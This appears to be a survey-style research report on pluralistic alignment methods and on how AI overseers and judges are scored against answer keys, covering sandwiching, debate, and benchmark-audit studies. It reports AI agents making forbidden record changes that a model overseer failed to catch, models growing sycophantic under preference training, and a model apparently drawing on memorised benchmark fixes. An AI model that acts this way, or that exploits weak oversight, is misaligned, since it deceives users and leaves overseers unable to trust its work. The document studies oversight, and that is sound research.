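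*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports a counterargument that ordinary training may be compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational replies usually include a few different views. The two positions concern different kinds of variety. A chatbot that gives everyone the same essay about the father's three options presents the full range in each reply, even though its replies don't vary. Multiple-choice tests can't detect the range within a reply. Reinforcement learning may even increase that range with the right reward. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives.

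### Choosing one policy for everyone

Often a chatbot knows nothing about its user, or its developer wants to treat everyone alike. The developer then has to choose one policy, which here means one set of probabilities for the possible replies to a prompt. If the developer knew how much each person would benefit from each reply, they could maximise the average benefit or the benefit to whoever is worst off. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers both:

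w = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where uᵢ is the benefit to person i and α expresses how much the developer dislikes inequality. At α = 0, w is the average. As α grows, w approaches the lowest benefit that anyone gets. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the nth root of all the benefits multiplied together.) Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but at α = 2 the first reply still scores 2 and the second scores 1.5.

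In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group. According to Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Chakraborty and colleagues were concerned that ordinary training may follow the majority group and ignore a minority. Their method fits a reward model to each group and trains the chatbot to raise the expected score of the lowest-scoring group.

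Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, does not use scores. Its goal is a policy that no other policy would beat on average when a randomly chosen person compares their replies to the same prompt. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the policy gives each reply a third of the time. If one reply beats every other in a direct vote, the policy always gives that reply, unless the developer limits how far it can move from the starting model. For the three replies about running, which 51 people ranked A, B, C and 49 ranked B, C, A, Nash learning would therefore choose A, while the Borda count chose B. The clumsy reply C no longer affects the outcome, but the 49 people always get the reply they like least.

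### A worked case

Suppose 30 percent of a college-advice chatbot's users are low-income students, who get a benefit of 1 from a reply that mentions the Pell Grant and 0 from a shorter reply that doesn't. The other 70 percent get 0 from the first reply and 0.2 from the second.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula, in which the score gap is β times the difference in benefit. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the reply that benefits them more. At β = 5, the students choose the reply with the grant 99.3 percent of the time. The other users care less, so they choose the shorter reply only 73.1 percent of the time. Overall, the reply with the grant wins 0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 48.6 percent of comparisons. Because this is just under half, both a single-score reward model and Nash learning favour leaving the grant out.

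| Policy, with no limit on moving from the starting model | Benefit to students | Benefit to others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention the grant (single score or Nash learning) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Always mention it (best average) | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Mention it one time in six (max-min) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The max-min policy makes the two groups equally well off, but it gives up nearly half of the best possible average. It also depends on information that comparisons don't contain. Suppose the other users got 0.5 from the longer reply and 0.7 from the shorter one. The difference would still be 0.2, so they would make the same choices, and always mentioning the grant would still give the best average. But the max-min policy would now mention it 58 percent of the time.

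Halpern and colleagues describe another obstacle to protecting the worst-off. If each person makes only one comparison, a 50–50 vote can come from a population that doesn't care or from one split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. A developer who wants to use max-min therefore needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, even though the resulting policy treats everyone alike.

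### How far a method can fall short

In the worked case, leaving out the grant produced an average benefit of 0.14 when 0.30 was possible, which is 2.14 times as much. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the largest such ratio across all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons and benefits between 0 and 1. A method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the best possible average.

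They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

if each person makes one comparison and the number of possible replies is large. The cause is that comparisons understate strong preferences. The students' benefit from their preferred reply was five times as large as the other users', but it moved their choices only about twice as far from 50–50 (to 99.3 percent instead of 73.1).

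Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. A single-score reward model does worse because it can lose a factor of up to D twice. Its distortion is higher than D but at most D² when the chatbot can move freely from the starting model.

| β | Distortion of Nash learning (D) | Upper bound for a single score (D²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If the developer limits how far the chatbot can move from the starting model, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the shortfall for single-score training can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction that also works with small numbers. Suppose reply A is a general answer worth 0.2 to 97 percent of users, B is a specialised answer worth 1 to the other 3 percent, and C is an excellent answer worth 1 to the 97 percent. All other benefits are 0. C appears in the comparison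 data 150 times as often as A or B, but the starting model almost never writes it and the limit keeps it rare, so in practice training can only shift the chatbot between A and B.

At β = 5, A beats B in 71 percent of direct comparisons. But B beats C 3.6 percent of the time and A beats C only 3.2 percent, because the few users who want B nearly always choose it. The reward model learns mostly from comparisons with C, so it gives B a higher score than A. Training then moves the chatbot towards B, which has an average benefit of 0.03, although A's is 0.194. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it only compares policies that the limit allows, and those rarely produce C.

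These guarantees describe the worst case, and single-score training may do much better on ordinary data. The example with reply C requires comparison data that look very different from the starting model's replies. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can become when the data match those replies. They also treat each prompt separately, which leaves out the errors a real model makes when it applies what it has learned to new prompts. A guarantee about the average also doesn't protect minorities. In the worked case, the students got nothing even under the best available guarantee.

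### Different replies for different groups

If the chatbot knew which users were low-income students, it could mention the grant only to them. The students would get 1 and other users 0.2, raising the average to 0.44, more than any single set of probabilities could achieve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for chatbots that have this kind of information.

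When nobody belongs to more than one group, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each group. But a user might be a student, a parent and a recent immigrant, and 20 overlapping groups allow more than a million combinations. GLHF handles this by keeping a set of reply probabilities for each group, combining those of all the groups a user belongs to, and updating them after that user's single comparison. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, every group's average benefit comes within a factor of D of what the best fixed policy for that group would provide. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply and the chatbot is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

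The data required grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that share is 1 percent rather than 10 percent, about ten times as many comparisons are needed overall.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93 percent of the benefit of its own best policy instead of 78 percent. But they simulated the comparisons from the ratings, and preferences about coffee may be much simpler than preferences about advice. The guarantee also applies only to group averages, so someone who disagrees with most of their group could still be badly served. And the developer has to decide in advance which groups to include.

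### Standards that don't depend on preferences

Averaging, max-min and Nash learning all take people's preferences as given. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that these preferences are the wrong target. They want AI systems to aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Under their proposal, developers could adapt everything else. Some adaptations affect only the form of a reply, such as its language or level of formality, while others reflect real trade-offs between values, such as individualism and collectivism. But a chatbot should not treat bribery as acceptable because it is common where the user lives.

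Part of their case is that people reward replies they wouldn't endorse on reflection, and PRISM-X provides some support for this. Training on people's preferences made the models more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, although Kirk, Liu and colleagues warn that the long-term effects could be harmful. Yet PRISM's participants rated factual accuracy very highly when asked about it directly in the survey. This is evidence against relying on choices made in the moment, but also a reason to think that people would vote for much of Kazeev and Phan's floor.

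Kazeev and Phan also argue that many people hold harmful values. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to be raised properly, so a chatbot that reproduced the views of the world's adults would recommend it in about three answers out of ten. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that 68 percent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people who agree may be complaining about corruption, not approving of it.

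Pluralists can reply that their proposals already include limits. Sorensen and colleagues' definition lets a developer restrict the set of reasonable answers, for example for safety. They also say that developers may want to prevent steering toward some viewpoints, such as hate speech, and suggest that a limit on reasonableness could stop a distributional model from repeating harmful opinions. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge these limits but object that the field treats them as secondary to representing people. They want developers to state the limits openly and put them first. On many questions the two sides would act the same way. Kazeev and Phan think advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age is incompetent, so they too would want the chatbot to adapt its answer about the father.

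A harder problem is that the floor may exclude less than Kazeev and Phan intend. They distinguish its standards from other values by what each is checked against: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. But by their own count, physically punishing children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate chatbot would have to report the evidence that it harms children, but a parent could accept that evidence and still value obedience more. Hostility to same-sex couples need not rest on a factual claim either. A developer seems to need a further moral standard, such as human rights, to rule these values out, and people disagree about those standards too.

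### Who sets the limits

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a minimum level of public support for an answer or filter out unreasonable answers from the top down, and leave the choice open. A poll lets people affected by the limit take part, but it can exclude a minority's view just because few people hold it, and its result depends on who the annotators are. A top-down filter can protect an unpopular but well-supported answer, but it gives the developer the power to decide which answers are well supported.

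Kazeev and Phan reject majority approval as a test of the limits, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They propose that developers publish each version of the limits with reasons, and that affected communities, researchers and regulators be able to challenge it. This would make the limits easier to contest, but someone would still have to rule on the challenges. Kazeev and Phan say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the limits in practice. These bodies are well placed to test whether a chatbot gets facts right, but it is less clear why they should decide which moral views it may express. Fleisig and colleagues would have experts judge facts and communities decide their own norms, which would give that decision to the people who live with the result.

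Developers also set limits that nobody presents as moral decisions, such as which replies annotators see, which groups a method protects and how much inequality to accept. They could make these choices easier to check by asking annotators separately which reply they prefer and whether any reply should be off limits, and by keeping both answers. If a dataset contains only the replies that passed the developer's filter, outsiders can't tell whether a view is missing because few people held it or because the developer removed it.

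## Scoring overseers against a single answer key

An answer key is hardest to get where oversight matters most, for example when an AI system outperforms every available expert. Researchers call methods that might still work in that situation "scalable oversight" and test them on easier tasks that do have a key.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind, known as sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked it out in detail. The name refers to the model's position, since it is better at the task than a typical person but worse than an expert. The full design runs as follows:

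1. Non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably. People without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from it, for instance. They can question or retrain the model as they like, but they can't consult experts or anything experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the model has become reliable.
3. Experts examine the model's work and judge whether the non-experts succeeded.
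4. If they did not, the researchers change the method of oversight and start again.

The non-experts are in the same position as anyone supervising a model that knows more than they do, except that somebody can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts in step 3 with the answers that came with two multiple-choice datasets. MMLU consists mostly of practice exam questions, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they had to get information from a chatbot that often made mistakes. For each dataset, five people answered 100 questions with the chatbot and 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others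 without the chatbot, because sandwiching requires participants who lack some of the necessary skill or knowledge.

| Percentage of answers that matched the key | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Chatbot alone, with the best method of prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the chatbot | 78.0 | 86.0 |
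| Experts, according to earlier publications | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants working with the chatbot did better than either the participants or the chatbot alone. They saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the work.

Bowman and colleagues list their reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as a limitation of their experiment. Some of the questions may have been somewhat ambiguous, however. Participants found the chatbot less useful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, and careful readers can disagree about a story's message even when the answer key lists only one of the four options as correct.

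### Where debate experiments get their keys

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which is right half the time.

One way to get an answer key is to ask about a text that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Michael and colleagues (2023) did this and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 instead. The researchers recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and scored their verdicts against "factual ground truth". Debate again led to higher accuracy than consultancy. When a consultant argued against a mainstream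 judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. The two groups of judges held systematically different views, but the claims were factual, so the researchers had good reason not to count both views as correct.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own answer key. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that the policy focused on exploratory research. Anyone can check which is true in historical records.

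Each human judge first picked the statement they believed, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general subject, to measure both how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
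|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant for people and for GPT-5.2, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could have been chance. The human result is encouraging but modest, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. (The table shows the language models without any false beliefs assigned to them, which is partly why they started so much higher.)

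A judge can also supply labels for training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Its verdict is meant to serve as a reward. If the answer key for such an experiment is unreliable, a developer may choose the wrong method of producing rewards and then use it on problems that have no key.

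### What a checkable key makes possible

The best argument for a single answer key is that overseers can be consistent, confident and wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. If the researchers had measured only agreement, the stronger consultants would have looked more helpful.

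Confidence can mislead in the same way, and in Bowman and colleagues' study nobody would have known without an answer key. Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54 to 80 percent, but they were right only 75 percent of the time. Even when their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99 percent, they were right only 81 percent of the time.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example from customer service. Im ran 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents can look up and change the records of an airline or a shop. Two people labelled 120 of them. In 11 of those, the agent had changed a record against company policy, for example by cancelling a reservation the customer wasn't entitled to cancel. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as an overseer, read the conversations and passed all 11. It was also very consistent,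 giving the same verdict on 98.2 percent of all conversations when Im ran it twice. A simple program that checked for forbidden changes to records caught all 11.

An answer key can be wrong even when a question has only one correct answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared an inexpensive automated judge, JEV, with GPT-6 on HaluEval, a dataset for testing whether judges can detect made-up answers. On a subset of 240 answers, JEV disagreed with the key 30 times and GPT-6 32 times. A member of the team then reviewed the disputed answers without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. Both judges had been marked wrong on 26 of these answers, and the reviewer found that the evidence did not support the key's label for 24 of them.

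With the corrected key, JEV's score rose from 87.5 to 95.8 percent and GPT-6's from 86.7 to 98.3 percent, which put GPT-6 ahead. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because the reviewer looked at few answers on which both judges had matched the original key, and some of those labels could also be wrong. But this kind of fault is straightforward to fix, because the evidence supports one label and the researchers can put it in the key.

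### Three experts and a split

A different problem arises when experts disagree and neither side is mistaken. Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 replies from a health assistant. Experts are unanimous about 700 of them. On each of the other 300, as with the reply about running with a cold, 60 percent of experts hold one legitimate view and 40 percent hold the other. For each reply, the researchers ask three randomly chosen experts and put the majority's answer in the key.

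The probability that at least two of the three experts hold the commoner view is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A jury theorem uses the same calculation, except that 0.6 here is the share of experts who hold a view rather than each expert's chance of being right. On average, the key will contain the more common view for about 194 of the 300 divided replies and the less common view for about 106.

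| Overseer | Matches on unanimous replies | Matches on divided replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the commoner view | 700 | 194 | 89.4% |
| Another expert, chosen at random for each reply | 700 | 159 | 85.9% |
| Always gives the rarer view | 700 | 106 | 80.6% |

None of these overseers has made a mistake. The first loses more than 10 points because the majority of a three-person panel sometimes holds the rarer view, and the last loses almost 20 for having a different standard from most experts.

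The scores can also rank a worse overseer above a better one. Suppose an overseer gives the more common view on every divided reply but misjudges one in eight of the unanimous ones, perhaps by missing dangerous advice. This overseer scores 80.7 percent, slightly more than the one who gives the less common view and never makes a mistake.

Asking more experts would make this comparison worse. If the key came from one expert per reply, the overseer with the more common view would score 88 percent and the overseer with the rarer view 82 percent. With a very large panel, the key would nearly always contain the more common view, and their scores would be about 100 and 70 percent. The key would be more stable, but the gap between two faultless overseers would grow from 6 points to about 30. This happens because the researchers accept only one answer per reply, even when experts consider more than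 one reasonable.

### How much of the gap an overseer has closed

Researchers often want to know how close an oversight method brings people to the best possible performance. Suppose an overseer scores 70 percent alone and 82 percent with an AI assistant, on the same 1,000 replies. If the researchers take 100 percent as the ceiling, the assistant has closed 12 of 30 points, or 40 percent of the gap. But an overseer who can't know which experts were on each panel can expect to score at most 89.4 percent. Against that ceiling, the assistant has closed 12 of 19.4 points, or 62 percent.

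A research team that believes the first figure may conclude that the overseer still makes many mistakes and spend the next year trying to fix them. According to the second figure, more than half of the remaining 18 points are lost on divided replies, and no amount of extra care would recover those points.

The choice of ceiling matters in real experiments too. On QuALITY, the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by 28.2 points, which is 55 percent of the distance to a perfect score but 63 percent of the distance to the published figure for experts. On MMLU, the corresponding figures are 43 and 55 percent. Experts may fall short of 100 percent because they made mistakes, because the key contains errors, or because some questions have more than one defensible answer, and these causes can't be separated using the expert figures alone. The MMLU expert figure is also only an estimate of how a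 committee of experts would do.

A higher score doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose an overseer starts with the less common view on all 300 divided replies, and an assistant persuades them to adopt the more common one. Their score rises from 80.6 to 89.4 percent, although their original answers weren't wrong. In a debate experiment, this would look like evidence that debate corrects errors. Carro and colleagues used factual statements, so they could reasonably treat a switch to the true statement as a correction. An experiment on how cautious a health assistant should be would need some other way to tell correction from persuasion.

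### Tests that reject working code

Code may have this problem too, even though anyone can run it and see what happens. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests the model can't see, some of which were written for the programmers' original fix. The tests are the answer key, and researchers could also use them to score an overseer who judges whether a change works.

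OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark's answer key. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems.

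- In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected others that worked. One problem asked for a program that draws diagrams of code to take account of type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds). The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for something the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three.
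- The remaining 5.1 percent had various other faults.

An overseer who approved a working solution with a different function name from the one in the answer key would lose a point for a correct judgment. This could happen even if every engineer agreed that both solutions work, because only one would match the key.

OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark is faulty. But 59.4 percent of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16 percent of the whole set. If those 82 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

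Models could solve some of the problems because they knew more about the key than they should. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that the parameter had probably been added to the software around that time. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had seen information about the fix during training. A key that arbitrarily accepts only one of several good answers therefore gives an advantage to models that have seen it.

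Expert review had not prevented the problem. When OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out unfair ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* already named over-specific tests and vague descriptions as faults in the original benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the Verified set "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page tracking models' results.

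### Labels settled in a meeting

Im's study of customer-service agents shows that an answer key can be dependable for one question and doubtful for another. Two annotators answered three questions about each of 120 conversations, then met to settle the 80 of 360 labels on which they still disagreed.

Im used the finished key to compare four automated evaluators: tau2-bench's own scoring, a language model, the same model with the policy document, and the simple program that checked for changed records. Im then repeated the comparison using only the labels the annotators had agreed on before the meeting.

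| Question | Annotators' agreement | Kappa | Did the evaluators' order change without the settled labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 | No |
| Did it change records only when it should? | 75% | 0.48 | No |
| Did it follow the policy? | 74% | 0.31 | Yes |

For the first two questions, the conclusions did not depend on the meeting. For the third, the evaluators' ranking changed, but their confidence intervals overlapped in both comparisons, so neither ranking is reliable. Leaving out disputed labels also reduced the number of conversations from 120 to 89, which could itself have changed the ranking. Im makes no claim about which evaluator is best at judging compliance. None of the evaluators matched the key more often than a rule that always answered "compliant".

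On the third question, the annotators had at first agreed on only 65 percent of conversations, so they met to clarify the criterion and then independently relabelled every conversation. Agreement rose to 74 percent, but kappa barely changed, because both annotators now chose "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

Their new criterion was that an agent complies if the final result does, even if it broke a rule on the way and corrected itself. This is reasonable for a company that cares mostly about outcomes, but a company that wants its agents to follow procedure could just as reasonably count the breach as non-compliance. An overseer with that stricter standard would lose marks against Im's key for every corrected breach, though it had read the same policy as the annotators.

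This may affect how we interpret the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model Im tested as an overseer. With the policy document, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Im concludes that the document made it too strict. Given how many it failed, that is probably true, but some of those verdicts could reflect a different view of corrected breaches, and the agreement score can't be used to separate them from excessive strictness.

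### When a model's verdict is the key

Many chatbot benchmarks have no human answer key and use a language model's judgments instead. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a model scores one reasonable way of handling an unclear request higher than another. For requests that lacked necessary information, the model gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to replies that asked what the user meant and 8.48 to replies that answered several possible meanings.

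They found the same tendency in WildBench, the benchmark of real users' requests that they had searched for divisive prompts. Eight of the 50 prompts that their reward model ranked most divisive were unclear, and for six of those, at least one chatbot had asked for clarification. The clarifying reply lost in five of the six. In another 21 cases, one chatbot did what the user asked and another refused, and the judge always preferred the one that complied.

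Six cases is a small sample, and the replies may have differed in more than their approach to ambiguity. A reply that covers several meanings can also be more useful, because the user gets an answer immediately. So the lower scores don't prove that the judge was wrong about any particular reply.

They do show how a benchmark can turn one approach into the standard without anyone choosing it. Suppose a health assistant responds to the question about running with a cold by asking whether the user has a fever. Some users would want to be asked, and others would find it irritating. If the benchmark's judge consistently scores immediate answers higher, a developer who trains the assistant to score well will teach it to stop asking. A human overseer who preferred the question would also lose points when scored against the judge's verdicts. Reversing the verdicts would only shift the penalty to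 people who want an immediate answer.

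## Scoring overseers when several judgments are acceptable

Researchers can score overseers without requiring one right answer per item. They could give credit for any answer that qualified experts accept, measure how closely an overseer's answers match the experts' votes, or test whether an overseer agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. These scores can rank the same overseers differently.

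### Credit, closeness and agreement

In the earlier example of 1,000 replies from a health assistant, experts are unanimous about 700 and split 60/40 between two legitimate views on each of the other 300. The answer key used the majority answer of three randomly chosen experts for each reply. Under that key, an overseer who made no mistakes but held the less common view scored 80.6 percent, and one who held the more common view but misjudged an eighth of the unanimous replies scored 80.7 percent. If either view earns credit on the divided replies, the first overseer scores 100 percent and the second 91.3 percent.

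Researchers can measure closeness by adding up the differences between the overseer's answer and the experts' shares, as the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement did. An overseer who gives the more common view on a divided reply is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 away from a 60/40 split, and one who gives the rarer view is 1.2 away. A wrong answer about a unanimous reply is 2 away. Averaged over all 1,000 replies, the faultless overseer with the rarer view is 0.36 away and the careless one 0.42. In this example, the measure penalizes mistakes more than dissent, though it still penalizes an overseer for holding the rarer view.

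When experts split 60 to 40 over a reply, the only perfect answer is "60 percent". That is a prediction about experts, and someone could get it right without being able to tell good advice from bad. A program that answered at random, giving the more common view 60 percent of the time, would also match the split if the researchers ran it often enough.

If a language model overseer's verdicts split 60/40 over many runs, it has not necessarily recognised two points of view, because its verdicts can vary for other reasons. The model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it outputs one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of this distribution consistently worked better than the single most likely verdict, so the spread contains useful information. But *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025)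 found that models' scores for the same text varied between runs, to the point of being "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It compares the model with one person at a time:

1. Leave out one expert. For each item, find the share of the remaining experts who agree with the overseer and the share who agree with the expert left out. The higher share wins the item, and a tie counts for both.
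2. Work out how often the overseer wins or ties, and how often the expert does.
3. Subtract a handicap, ε, from the expert's figure, because a model is cheaper than a person. The overseer beats the expert if its own figure is still higher by a statistically significant margin.
4. Repeat this for every expert. The overseer passes if it beats at least half of them.

In the running example, six annotators thought the reply about running with a cold was too cautious and four did not. A3 said "no". Among the other nine annotators, six agree with an overseer who says "yes" and three agree with A3, so the overseer beats A3 on this item. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

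A major strength of the test is that it doesn't treat 100 percent agreement as the standard. In one of the ten datasets, crowdworkers chose which of 16 relationships connected two words, and any two of them agreed only 33 percent of the time. GPT-4o passed on this dataset even though it matched the majority on only 38 percent of the items. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method.

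A model can pass without being as good as an expert, however. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. When they varied ε for four models, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05.

The test also favours the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories like these, the best possible overseer always predicts the majority vote. Suppose ten experts judge all 1,000 health replies, and the same four hold the rarer view every time. With ε at 0.2, the three methods give these results.

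| Overseer | Credit for any acceptable answer | Average distance from the experts' shares | Experts beaten in the alternative annotator test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, commoner view | 100% | 0.24 | 10 of 10 |
| No mistakes, rarer view | 100% | 0.36 | 4 of 10 (fails) |
| Commoner view, misjudges an eighth of the unanimous replies | 91.3% | 0.42 | 10 of 10 |

The faultless dissenter fails because the six experts do better on 300 replies, a 30-point difference that exceeds the handicap. The careless overseer trails them by fewer than nine points, so the handicap makes up for its mistakes. Calderon and colleagues' test suits tasks where the experts' differences are mostly error. They say that subjective tasks need other methods, and they suggest variants that give more weight to minority judgments.

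### What a forced choice hides

Of these methods, only giving credit for any acceptable answer scores both faultless overseers equally. But it requires a list of the answers experts accept, and their votes may not provide one, because an expert who has to choose between "yes" and "no" may think either is reasonable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how having several acceptable judgments affects the choice of a language model as an overseer. In the paper, a person's "response set" is all the options they consider reasonable for an item. A forced choice records only one of them. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) had given two reasons why an item can have more than one correct answer. The task may be ambiguous, meaning that it doesn't give enough information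 to settle on one interpretation, or vague, meaning that it doesn't show where to draw the line, as with the phrase "too cautious".

Suppose 100 experts judge whether a reply is risky. The reply tells someone with a bad headache to wait two days before calling a doctor. Forty experts accept only "no", 30 accept only "yes", and 30 think both answers are reasonable because it depends on what "bad" means. If each expert can give only one answer, the majority answer depends on which one the last 30 choose.

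| Choice of the 30 who accept both | Votes for "no" | Votes for "yes" | Majority label | Experts who accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose "no" | 70 | 30 | No | 60 |
| Half choose each | 55 | 45 | No | 60 |
| All choose "yes" | 40 | 60 | Yes | 60 |

Suppose 100 experts must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a reply is risky. Thirty would accept only "yes", 40 would accept only "no", and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 all choose "no", the answer key will contain "no" by 70 votes to 30. An overseer who calls the reply risky will then be marked wrong, although 60 experts would have accepted that judgment. A soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer, doesn't help, since it puts "yes" at 30 percent.

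Nor can anyone work backwards from the vote. A 70–30 result could come from 70 experts who accept only "no", in which case 30 percent accept "yes". It could also come from 70 who accept both answers and happened to choose "no", in which case everyone accepts "yes". In symbols,

share choosing "no" = n + f × b

where n is the share who accept only "no", b is the share who accept both, and f is the fraction of that second group who choose "no" when forced. Even a researcher who knew f would have one equation and two unknowns. Asking another thousand experts would make the 70 percent more precise without adding an equation.

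Guerdan and colleagues prove the general result that, under their model, researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has a separate option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question becomes fully specified if researchers add "maybe" and tell people to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This soon becomes impractical with more options, because five allow 31 response sets. It is then easier to let people tick every answer they accept.

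### Slips and forced choices

A vote can misrepresent experts because they made mistakes or because they had to leave out an answer they accept. Guerdan and colleagues treat these as separate steps:

O = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of people who hold each response set (40, 30 and 30 percent in the headache example). The error matrix E gives the probability that someone who holds one response set will record another by mistake. The translation matrix F gives the probability that someone who recorded a given set will choose each of its options when forced to pick one. O is the resulting split of votes.

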